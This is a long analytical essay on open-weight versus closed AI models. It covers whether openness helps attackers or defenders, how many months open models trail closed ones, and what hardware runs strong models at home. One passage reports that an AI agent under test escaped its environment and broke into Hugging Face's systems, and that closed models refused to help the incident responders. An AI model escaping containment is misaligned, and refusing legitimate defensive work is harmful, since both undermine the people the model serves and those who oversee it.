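Both camps have money at stake. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* cites a Mozilla report that found open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the money. Anthropic sells access to closed models. NVIDIA, which signed the letter, sells the chips that open models run on. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI educator and investor, has accused closed developers of stoking fear to hamper their open competitors, and Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever sought a ban. These financial interests are not evidence of whether a given model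 is dangerous, which is a good reason to want tests by people who sell neither models nor chips.

### Whether openness favors attackers or defenders

The best example for the defenders' side comes from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open models. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team tried to analyze the attack with closed American models, which refused to help. In a statement quoted by The Stack, the team complained that the models' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". As Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes, the team then used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, running it on the company's own machines to go through more than 17,000 records the attacker had left behind. Hugging Face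 then fixed the flaw and shut the intruder out. Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* adds that because the model ran locally, the company never had to send passwords and other sensitive data to an outside provider.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues from this that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's account of the dispute, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, calls this overstated and says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a hospital can't change its tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

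When SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that could serve both good and harmful ends. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. Hugging Face's team ran into roughly the same behavior. A model that refuses every suspicious request is useless to many defenders, but removing all refusals would help every attacker.

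A closed developer could avoid this by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for hacking. That would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had registered before the attack, and the company would still have had to send its data outside. So the incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need an unrestricted model on their own machines, but much weaker evidence that the whole public needs one, because a developer could vet an organization like Hugging Face.

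How much today's open models help attackers is also uncertain. In July, the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never managed the most serious kind of attack. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, managed it on 20 tasks on average. But GLM-5.3 came out within weeks and did much better than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in tests by its developer, Z.ai, so the reassuring result was soon out of date.

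Biology differs from computer security in how quickly defenders can act. The 2023 LessWrong discussion began with a scenario in which a terrorist uses a future open model to plan a pandemic. A commenter objected that the scenario gave the new model only to the terrorist, when the police and the companies that sell biological services would have it too. They would need an unrestricted version to recognize a disguised order, because a model that refuses to discuss attacks can't describe what one looks like. The commenter guessed that equal gains in intelligence favor defenders in the long run, but that attackers can move first in the short run.

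The biosecurity advocate agreed that any fair argument has to assume defenders have the same model, and that giving them early access would help. But he replied that order screening was neither universal nor mandatory, so a company that could spot a suspicious customer might not look. A better model can find a software weakness and write the repair on the same afternoon, but it can't manufacture a vaccine or persuade a government to pay for outbreak monitoring. Amodei makes the same point against the July letter, though as a worry that tests should settle, not as an established fact.

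The most serious problem for the open-access case is that its best evidence comes from computer security, while the worst fears concern disease. Two weeks of early access, like the period Z.ai gave its security partners, may be enough to repair important software, but nobody can rebuild public health in that time.

Still, the benefits in biology could be large. 1a3orn argued that if open models sped up ordinary laboratory work and terrorists' laboratory work by the same 40%, the world would probably gain, because so much more of the work is good. The supporter of open source who had stopped arguing that AI was useless said that nobody bans paper because weapons makers take notes. He would reconsider if AI turned out to help with biological weapons more than it helps with things in general. Another reader thought this was the wrong comparison and asked whether AI improves attack more than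 defense. That second standard is better for judging pandemics, because an equal percentage gain may still leave people worse off if a successful attack can kill millions before the defense is ready.

### What would change each side's mind

These positions can overlap. Someone can doubt that AI will turn beginners into experts and support open models for that reason, as 1a3orn largely does. Few people have said what would change their minds, so some of the evidence in the table is inferred from their arguments.

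| View | What it denies | Evidence that would count against it | Common ground with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | That better advice will take beginners past the expert threshold | Beginners with AI complete unfamiliar, multi-step work that similar beginners with the internet and textbooks can't | Like supporters of prevention, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favors inspections and export controls; like advocates of open access, many doubters oppose early limits on AI |
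| Prevention | That open-weight models will inevitably follow closed ones past the threshold | A developer publishes a model that tests have shown to be past it, and no government stops the release | Amodei values harmless open models and wants tests to settle the disputed risks |
| Open access | That wide access would do more harm than good; it accepts most of the forecast | AI helps attackers more than defenders, and early access doesn't close the gap | The July signatories admit that nobody can control released weights; some supporters would accept a delay that really ended |

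## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight model two to ten months behind the best closed one, though some people now count the lag in days. The lower estimates tend to come from public tests, and the higher ones from tests whose questions developers can't see. All these estimates are for the largest open models, so the lag is longer for models that can run on a home computer.

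### Starting and stopping the clock

The open-weight lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a chosen score on a test and the first open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model that reasoned at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open model R1, released on 20 January 2025, passed several of the scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach, so the lag for those scores was 130 days.

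A single test can give an odd answer, so researchers often use a scale that combines many. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that it treats each benchmark rather like one question in a larger exam. Each model gets a single number for its ability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. The expected score is then:

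score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises as ability increases beyond that point. Epoch fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models even if their scores come from partly different benchmarks.

Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026, five months (153 days) after Google released its closed Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 an ECI of 151.6, less than two points below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.45. But the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it may have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro, in which case five months overstates the lag.

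Epoch deals with this by re-estimating the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. If the open model beats an earlier closed leader in at least 5% of those runs, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. This lenient rule gives the four-month lag that people usually quote, which is the average from January to late May 2026. When Epoch required the open model's main estimate to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

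The average gap over the same period was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points takes nearly seven months, which is closer to the strict figure.

The lag also keeps growing after an open model is released, until a better one appears. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch's average includes this waiting time, which a list of release-day lags leaves out.

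Moonshot had already offered K3.1 Pro through its own online service on 23 October. The lag measured to that date is 52 days. For private use, though, only the date when Moonshot released the weights matters. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that until then "open-weight" described only an intention.

### Looking back and looking ahead

All the figures so far measure a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open model. Predicting when an open model will match today's best closed model requires the forward-looking gap, which nobody can observe yet. The two gaps are equal only if open models keep following at the same distance. If the best closed models suddenly get much better, the backward-looking gap can stay short for months while the forward-looking gap gets much longer.

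In July 2026, scaling01 estimated both gaps for Kimi K3. K3's preliminary ECI of about 155.5 put it between two closed models from February and March, which gave a backward gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward estimate was for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had launched in April, with an estimated ECI of 161. By extending the trend for the best Chinese models, scaling01 expected one to reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. Extending the trend for Moonshot or Z.ai alone gave late December 2026, a gap of nearly nine months. Adding the backward gap of about five months to Mythos Preview's launch date would have suggested an open match by September 2026.

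These forward estimates may be too long. Claude Fable 5.1, which K3.1 Pro matched on Raschka's measure, scored 166 on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If K3.1 Pro did as well on the ECI, an open model passed Mythos Preview's level within seven months. But Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, and models that tie on it may not tie on the ECI.

### General ability

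Epoch AI first estimated the lag with the ECI in October 2025, finding an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. The increase to four months in 2026 is smaller than the two-month difference between Epoch's generous and strict rules.

A separate 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks used the simple clock, mostly at steps of five percentage points. Open models were about four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. Training on a test's questions, or on very similar ones, raises a model's scores faster than its general ability. The larger gap on private questions suggests that open developers do more of this, or at least gain more from it. However, some of the private tests were only partly private, and the analysts had to judge case by case whether a missing model would have crossed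 a threshold first.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same pattern with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and the closed GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Leaked questions may not explain all of the difference between these gaps, because the tests measure different skills and strong models bunch together near the top of an easy test. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

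One test measures how well models reason about photographs of people's attempts to assemble IKEA furniture. It may be more relevant to a home laboratory, since the task is at least a little like watching a beginner work at a bench. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and that open models trailed closed ones by about seven months. The test has only 60 photographs from three builds, so the seven-month figure is rough.

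Another approach compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so their lead lets them finish tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). For a project that lasts weeks, that ratio may be more informative than the number of months.

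### Hacking

Several organizations have measured how far open models trail in hacking, and their results agree fairly well. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

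UK AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also couldn't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. Only the second problem would be likely to carry over to weeks of laboratory work.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. Earlier in the year, Lyptus Research had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in this skill by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch, found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

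In July, UK AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. In August, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, just short of the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. CAISI used its own version of the test, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an open model nearly made up the jump in about four months.

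A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. Developers publish security fixes some time before users receive them, and Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could use this gap to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions of it, for about $1,000 each. The lag shows how long defenders have had access to a better model, but it doesn't show whether the open model is already good enough to do harm.

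*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately made the model worse at hacking by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights. A lag in a dangerous skill can therefore reflect a developer's decision as well as a lack of ability, and the same could be true of biology.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
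| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | First model past each threshold | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on government-run tests | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | 4–7 months |
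| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task a model can finish | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Epoch's combined scale for hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |

### Whether the gap is closing

Across 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag between open models and the best closed ones stayed almost flat at just under five months, according to Dborin (2026) in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. A chart circulating in June 2026 seemed to show open models about to catch up on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's main ranking. Dborin extended that trend and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but didn't believe the projection.

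On 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), no open or soon-to-be-open model had done so well against the frontier before. The frontier then advanced, and *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index.

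In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that one of the new models, Claude Fable 5.2, had set a record of 174 on the ECI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That was 8 points above Fable 5.1, released at the start of September. Anthropic's gain in little more than two months was as large as the average gap between open and closed models earlier in the year.

On 3 December, the day Dborin's line reached zero, Fable 5.2 led Raschka's chart with 368 points, and K3.1 Pro had 337. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days earlier, so the American open models were about three months behind the Chinese ones.

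Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) still see a clear trend toward catching up. Their paper, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divides the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a closed developer made an advance that others then copied. They conclude that the time to copy it halves with each era. In the second era, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But if the third era starts with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the paper's own tests, the wait was six months, which is shorter than 8.5 months but well over half of it. Three eras are also very few points from which to draw a trend.

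By contrast, the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking was shrinking, and Dborin found that the gap across many tests was flat. Raschka's figures for the lag of individual releases go up and down: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag shortens with each open release and lengthens again with each closed one, but the evidence better fits a lag that has stayed around a few months for two years than one heading for zero.

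### Why the same model gets different lags

By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models in July 2026 by about a month and a half on the Intelligence Index but around five months on the ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index's weight. These skills are useful, and developers can train models heavily on them because a computer can check the answers. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a closed model that was then seven months old.

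Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. R1 passed several of o1-preview's scores after 130 days, but Cloutier and colleagues counted it as caught up only when an updated R1 matched o1-preview on their combined score, which took about twice as long. Users may still prefer a closed model even after an open one fully matches it on benchmarks. K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined test, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

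Tests sometimes overstate the lag because the model was set up badly. To keep their questions private, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can make a model perform worse without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by running the downloaded weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores.

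Unreleased models have the opposite effect. The public gap is measured from a closed model's release, but its developer may have had the model for months. Cloutier and colleagues write that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Open developers also finish training before they publish, so only the difference between the two delays affects the gap. scaling01 guesses that heavier safety testing at American companies might add about a month to the true gap.

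Governments can also delay releases. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Restrictions like these can make open models seem to be catching up when closed models are just being released later.

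These problems suggest that the lag for laboratory guidance is toward the long end of the range. There is no large public benchmark of beginners doing lab work that developers could train on, and the work depends on vision and on plans that last for weeks. The private tests, the furniture photographs and the simulated network attack all showed lags of roughly seven months or more.

### Why followers keep up

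Finding a new method usually takes longer than copying one. Rival laboratories had already been publishing research on having models reason for longer when OpenAI's o1-preview showed that this could make a model much better. That result told them where to spend their effort. Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever", and the history so far supports them.

Distillation makes copying faster still. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, or has the stronger model grade its own model's work. Anthropic has several times traced large-scale distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories. As scaling01 notes, nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since autumn 2025, which could be explained by distillation or by heavy training on the skills the index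 measures.

The computing needed to reach a given level of capability also falls after someone first reaches it. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored within two ECI points of it. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot used much less.

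Developers can also release a better model without training a new one from scratch. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from feedback. Moonshot likewise built K3.1 Pro on K3. A company with one good base model can therefore respond to a rival within a few months.

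Talent matters too, though it is harder to measure. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019, so the company had its own scientists well before the current AI race.

### What could widen the gap

The Chinese developers' largest disadvantage is a shortage of computing power. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Copying, which takes less computing, has made up for much of this so far, but it might not be enough if the next advances come mainly from larger models. According to scaling01, several American companies are working on models with around 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as K3. Post-training also needs more computing than it used to, and Moonshot increased it substantially for K3.1 Pro.

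American open models could reduce the dependence on China. Meta had suggested it might keep its best models closed, but it has since released the weights of Muse Spark Open, and Amazon now has an open model, Ergo. Either company could still decide to keep its future models closed.

Some developers also attach more conditions than they used to. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $20 million by running the model for others (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*). GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. These terms are aimed at large businesses and would hardly affect someone running a downloaded copy at home. It would matter much more to that person if a developer stopped publishing its best weights.

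Closed developers could also become more secretive and offer their strongest models only to selected customers. Competitors would then have fewer answers to train on and less idea of which methods had worked. The true gap would probably grow, but the measured gap might shrink because most of these comparisons use only publicly available models.

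## What it takes to run a strong model at home

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on general tests, but hardly anyone can run them at home, mostly because their computers don't have enough memory. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the model's weights in fast memory, normally the memory on its graphics card. The largest open models need more than 40 times as much memory as the best gaming cards have.

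### Memory for the weights

The memory that a model's weights take up follows from a simple rule:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Users can save space by rounding them to fewer bits, which is called quantization. Home users commonly choose 4 bits.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's official description, *Kimi K3*, lists its weights as 4-bit. The weights therefore take up 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 1,400 GB. At the same precision, a model with 32 billion parameters needs only 16 GB, which fits on a 32 GB consumer card such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090.

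Real files are somewhat larger than the rule gives, because some parts of a model are usually stored with more bits. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* puts the Kimi K3 download at about 1,560 GB. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, tried a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba and found that the full version took up 55.6 GB, compared with 54 GB by the rule, and a roughly 4-bit version took up 16.8 GB, compared with 13.5 GB.

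Kimi K3 uses only about 4% of its parameters at a time, but this doesn't reduce the memory it needs. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning most of it consists of many small networks ("experts"), and it uses 16 out of 896 for each token. The next token may need a different 16, so the computer has to keep all of them available.

Better gaming cards won't solve the problem soon. NVIDIA's best gaming card had 24 GB of memory in 2020 and 32 GB in 2025. If memory kept growing by a third every four to five years, it would take more than 50 years for one card to hold Kimi K3. The forecast that every home computer will have an expert AI therefore depends mainly on models getting smaller.

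### Working memory and speed

A model also needs memory for the conversation, because it stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written. In Qwen3-32B, a fairly typical small model from 2025, each token adds 2,048 numbers in each of 64 layers, or about 0.26 MB at two bytes per number. A session of 65,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, needs about 17 GB on top of the 16 GB for the weights, which is slightly too much for a 32 GB card.

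Storing these results at half the precision brings the total down to about 25 GB. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested four small models on consumer cards and found that this allowed sessions of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens even on 16 GB cards. They cite tests in which it preserved more than 99% of accuracy. Using 4-bit weights reduced quality more, by about 2–4%.

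A laboratory guide needs a lot of working memory to keep track of weeks of notes and pictures. Newer models use less of it. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, keeps a fixed-size memory in three of every four layers, according to *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI agent.

A model's speed depends on how fast the computer can read its weights, since the computer has to read every weight it uses once for each token. An RTX 5090 can read up to 1.8 TB a second, so it can run a 16 GB model at no more than about 110 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads.

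Someone could also leave Kimi K3 on a large, fast disk and read the weights from there. Each token uses 104 billion parameters, or 52 GB. At 10 GB a second, that takes more than five seconds per token, so a 10,000-token answer (including the model's reasoning) would take over 14 hours. Keeping the most often used experts in memory would speed this up somewhat. The model would still be too slow to guide a beginner in real time by watching them work, but someone could get a plan from it overnight.

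### Between a gaming card and a data center

People who want to run a larger model can combine several cards. Knoop and Holtmann split each layer of a model across two cards, which pools their memory but makes them exchange results at every layer. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a talk by the founder of a company that helps people run AI locally, describes larger setups. GLM-4.5 Air, an open model from 2025, needed four RTX 3090 gaming cards or one professional card. Its much larger successor, GLM-5.2, runs on a server with eight professional cards or on a DGX Station, an NVIDIA workstation that fits under a desk.

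Some computers let the graphics processor use the main memory, so they can run fairly large models without a separate card. Faisal (2026), in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*, describes a 26-billion-parameter model that runs on a Mac with 32 GB. Edge0 (2026) claims that its own 145-billion-parameter model needs at most 29 GB on a compatible laptop while writing over 80 tokens a second. Fitting the whole model in 29 GB would leave only 1.6 bits per parameter, so either the parameters are rounded drastically or part of the model stays on disk. It is hard to know how much ability the model loses until outsiders have tested it.

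| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | What can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One gaming card |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | One 32 GB gaming card |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | A DGX Station or eight professional cards |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | A data-center server |

Renting is the easiest way to use the largest models. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the rental company Vast.ai, says a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips is enough to run the model. Moonshot itself recommends at least 64 chips, presumably so that many people can use the model at once.

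A rented server is more private than a closed service but less private than a home computer. The model's developer can't see the requests, but the server's owner could, and normally has a payment record too. Knoop and Holtmann say rented cards offer more privacy than an ordinary AI service, but with "limited guarantees". They rented their test machines on a marketplace where the owner may be a stranger. A would-be poisoner who rents a server therefore takes a risk that someone with a local model avoids, although nobody may be looking.

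### The home lag

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. One of its main measures was GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. EXAONE 4.0 32B, an open model that the South Korean company LG released on 15 July 2025, scored 74%. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% on 5 December 2024, just over seven months earlier.

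Seven months slightly understates the lag, because EXAONE hadn't quite matched o1. No small model in Epoch's data had yet reached o1's GPQA score, so by a strict count the lag was still growing. EXAONE was also one point behind o1 on Artificial Analysis's index and two points behind on MMLU-Pro, another exam. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, which would make the lag longer in real use.

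By spring 2026, small models had easily passed o1. The table compares them with the best closed models of 2025, whose scores come from Epoch. The GPQA scores for the two 2026 models come from *Qwen 3.6 27B vs Gemma 4 31B*, a comparison by the technology website Robo Rhythms, so small differences in how people ran the test could affect how the models compare. The index scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026).

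| Home-sized model | Closed model | Test | Home lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025: 74% | o1, December 2024: 75% | GPQA | 7 months |
| Gemma 4 31B, April 2026: 84% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025: 84% | GPQA | About 12 months |
| Qwen3.6-27B, April 2026: 88% | Grok 4, July 2025: 87% | GPQA | 9 months |
| Qwen3.5 27B, by April 2026: 42 | GPT-5 on medium effort, August 2025: 42 | Artificial Analysis index | At most 8 months |

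These figures suggest that Epoch's range of 6 to 12 months still held in spring 2026. If so, the lag for a model that fits on one card is roughly two to eight months longer than for the large open models. But GPT-5 had a stronger setting than medium, so Qwen3.5 27B hadn't matched the best closed model of August 2025. GPQA is also becoming too easy to separate strong models. The six large models in Moonshot's description of Kimi K3 all scored between 91% and 94% on it.

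The lag is harder to calculate for the newest small models because Artificial Analysis has since changed its index. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gave that model 52 points in August 2026, the highest score of any small open model. In December the same model scored only 20 on the new scale. 智东西, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) that Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25 on that scale, more than any other model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. GPT-6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, scored 28.

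Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index in October. If that score was already on the new scale, which seems likely, the best home-sized model scores less than half as high as the best large open one. Small models may be much further behind on difficult work than their GPQA scores suggest.

Most personal computers don't have a $2,500 graphics card. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* says that open models that run on a personal computer are accessible to billions of people, which is too optimistic for models of this kind. Used cards aren't necessarily a bargain. Osman said in 2026 that RTX 3090s from 2020 were selling for more than their original price.

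### Why models keep shrinking

Small models can learn from large ones through distillation. Developers can also train them for longer. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open models has roughly tripled each year since 2022. This makes training more expensive, but the developer pays for it only once, and every user gets a smaller model.

Better training in the later stages can also make up for a large difference in size. Alibaba says Qwen3.6-27B beats its older Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on all the major coding tests. Willison points out that the full version of the older model takes up 807 GB, more than 14 times as much as the newer one.

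Lower precision also helps, but the gains will soon run out. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 makes a model four times smaller. Going from 4 bits to 1 would only make it another four times smaller, and would damage its abilities much more.

Mixture-of-experts designs mostly save computing, not memory. Designers have started trying to save both. Inkling 2 Mini runs the same layers more than once, so it can do more computing without storing more weights. Qwen4-35B-A3B adds a table of 20.5 billion parameters to its main 35 billion, and Qwen lists 57 billion in all. The model looks up only 16 rows of the table for each token, according to Hermes, so the table doesn't need to be in the fastest memory. Keeping it elsewhere is probably how the model can run in 18 GB, as 智东西 claims in a headline, since at 4 bits the main part needs 17.5 GB and the whole model needs 28.5 GB.

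Osman expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after his talk. He relies on the "densing law", a finding in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves about every three and a half months. If 5 GB of the card's memory is kept free for working memory, GLM-5.2 would have to shrink from 372 GB to 27 GB, or about 14-fold. That would take just under four halvings, or about 13 months, so his forecast allows for some slowdown. Kimi K3 would have to shrink 52-fold, which would take nearly six halvings.

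The law is based on the results of 51 open models on five tests, which cover exam questions, reasoning, mathematics and short programs. None of these tests resembles guiding someone through weeks of laboratory work. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because another three years of it would fit Kimi K3's abilities into about 2 billion parameters, or 1 GB at 4 bits.

### Falling cost

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models between April 2024 and late 2025, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). To separate technical progress from competition and cheaper chips, the researchers looked only at open models and adjusted for falling hardware prices. That left about a threefold improvement each year from better models and methods.

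Prices fell much faster for difficult tasks. On GPQA, the price of achieving a score in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. Yet the total cost of testing a new model stayed flat or rose, because developers kept building larger models that reason for longer. The savings therefore go mainly to people who need a model above a fixed threshold, such as the expert threshold, rather than those who always want the best model.

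Small models have continued this trend in 2026. According to Hermes, an average task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $3.53 with Qwen3.8-27B and $0.55 with Qwen4-35B-A3B, which came out four months later. At home, the running cost is negligible. Knoop and Holtmann measured electricity costs of between 0.1 and 4 cents per million tokens for their small models.

But a cheaper model isn't always easier to run at home. Qwen4-35B-A3B costs less per task than its predecessor mainly because it does less computing, even though it has more parameters to store. Prices mostly reflect the amount of computing, while a home user is more likely to run out of memory. A model can therefore become very cheap to run on a company's servers long before it fits on a gaming graphics card.

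### Facts that small models lose

The main doubt about shrinking a model is whether it can still hold enough facts. A reasoning skill, once learned, applies to thousands of problems, but each rare fact takes up space and may be useful only occasionally. Laboratory work depends on many rare facts, such as an unusual way one kind of instrument fails.

Artificial Analysis found this weakness in the same models that matched GPT-5 overall. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers, both GPT-5 settings scored −10, while Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45. Letting the small models reason for longer can't close this gap, because reasoning can't recover a fact the model never stored.

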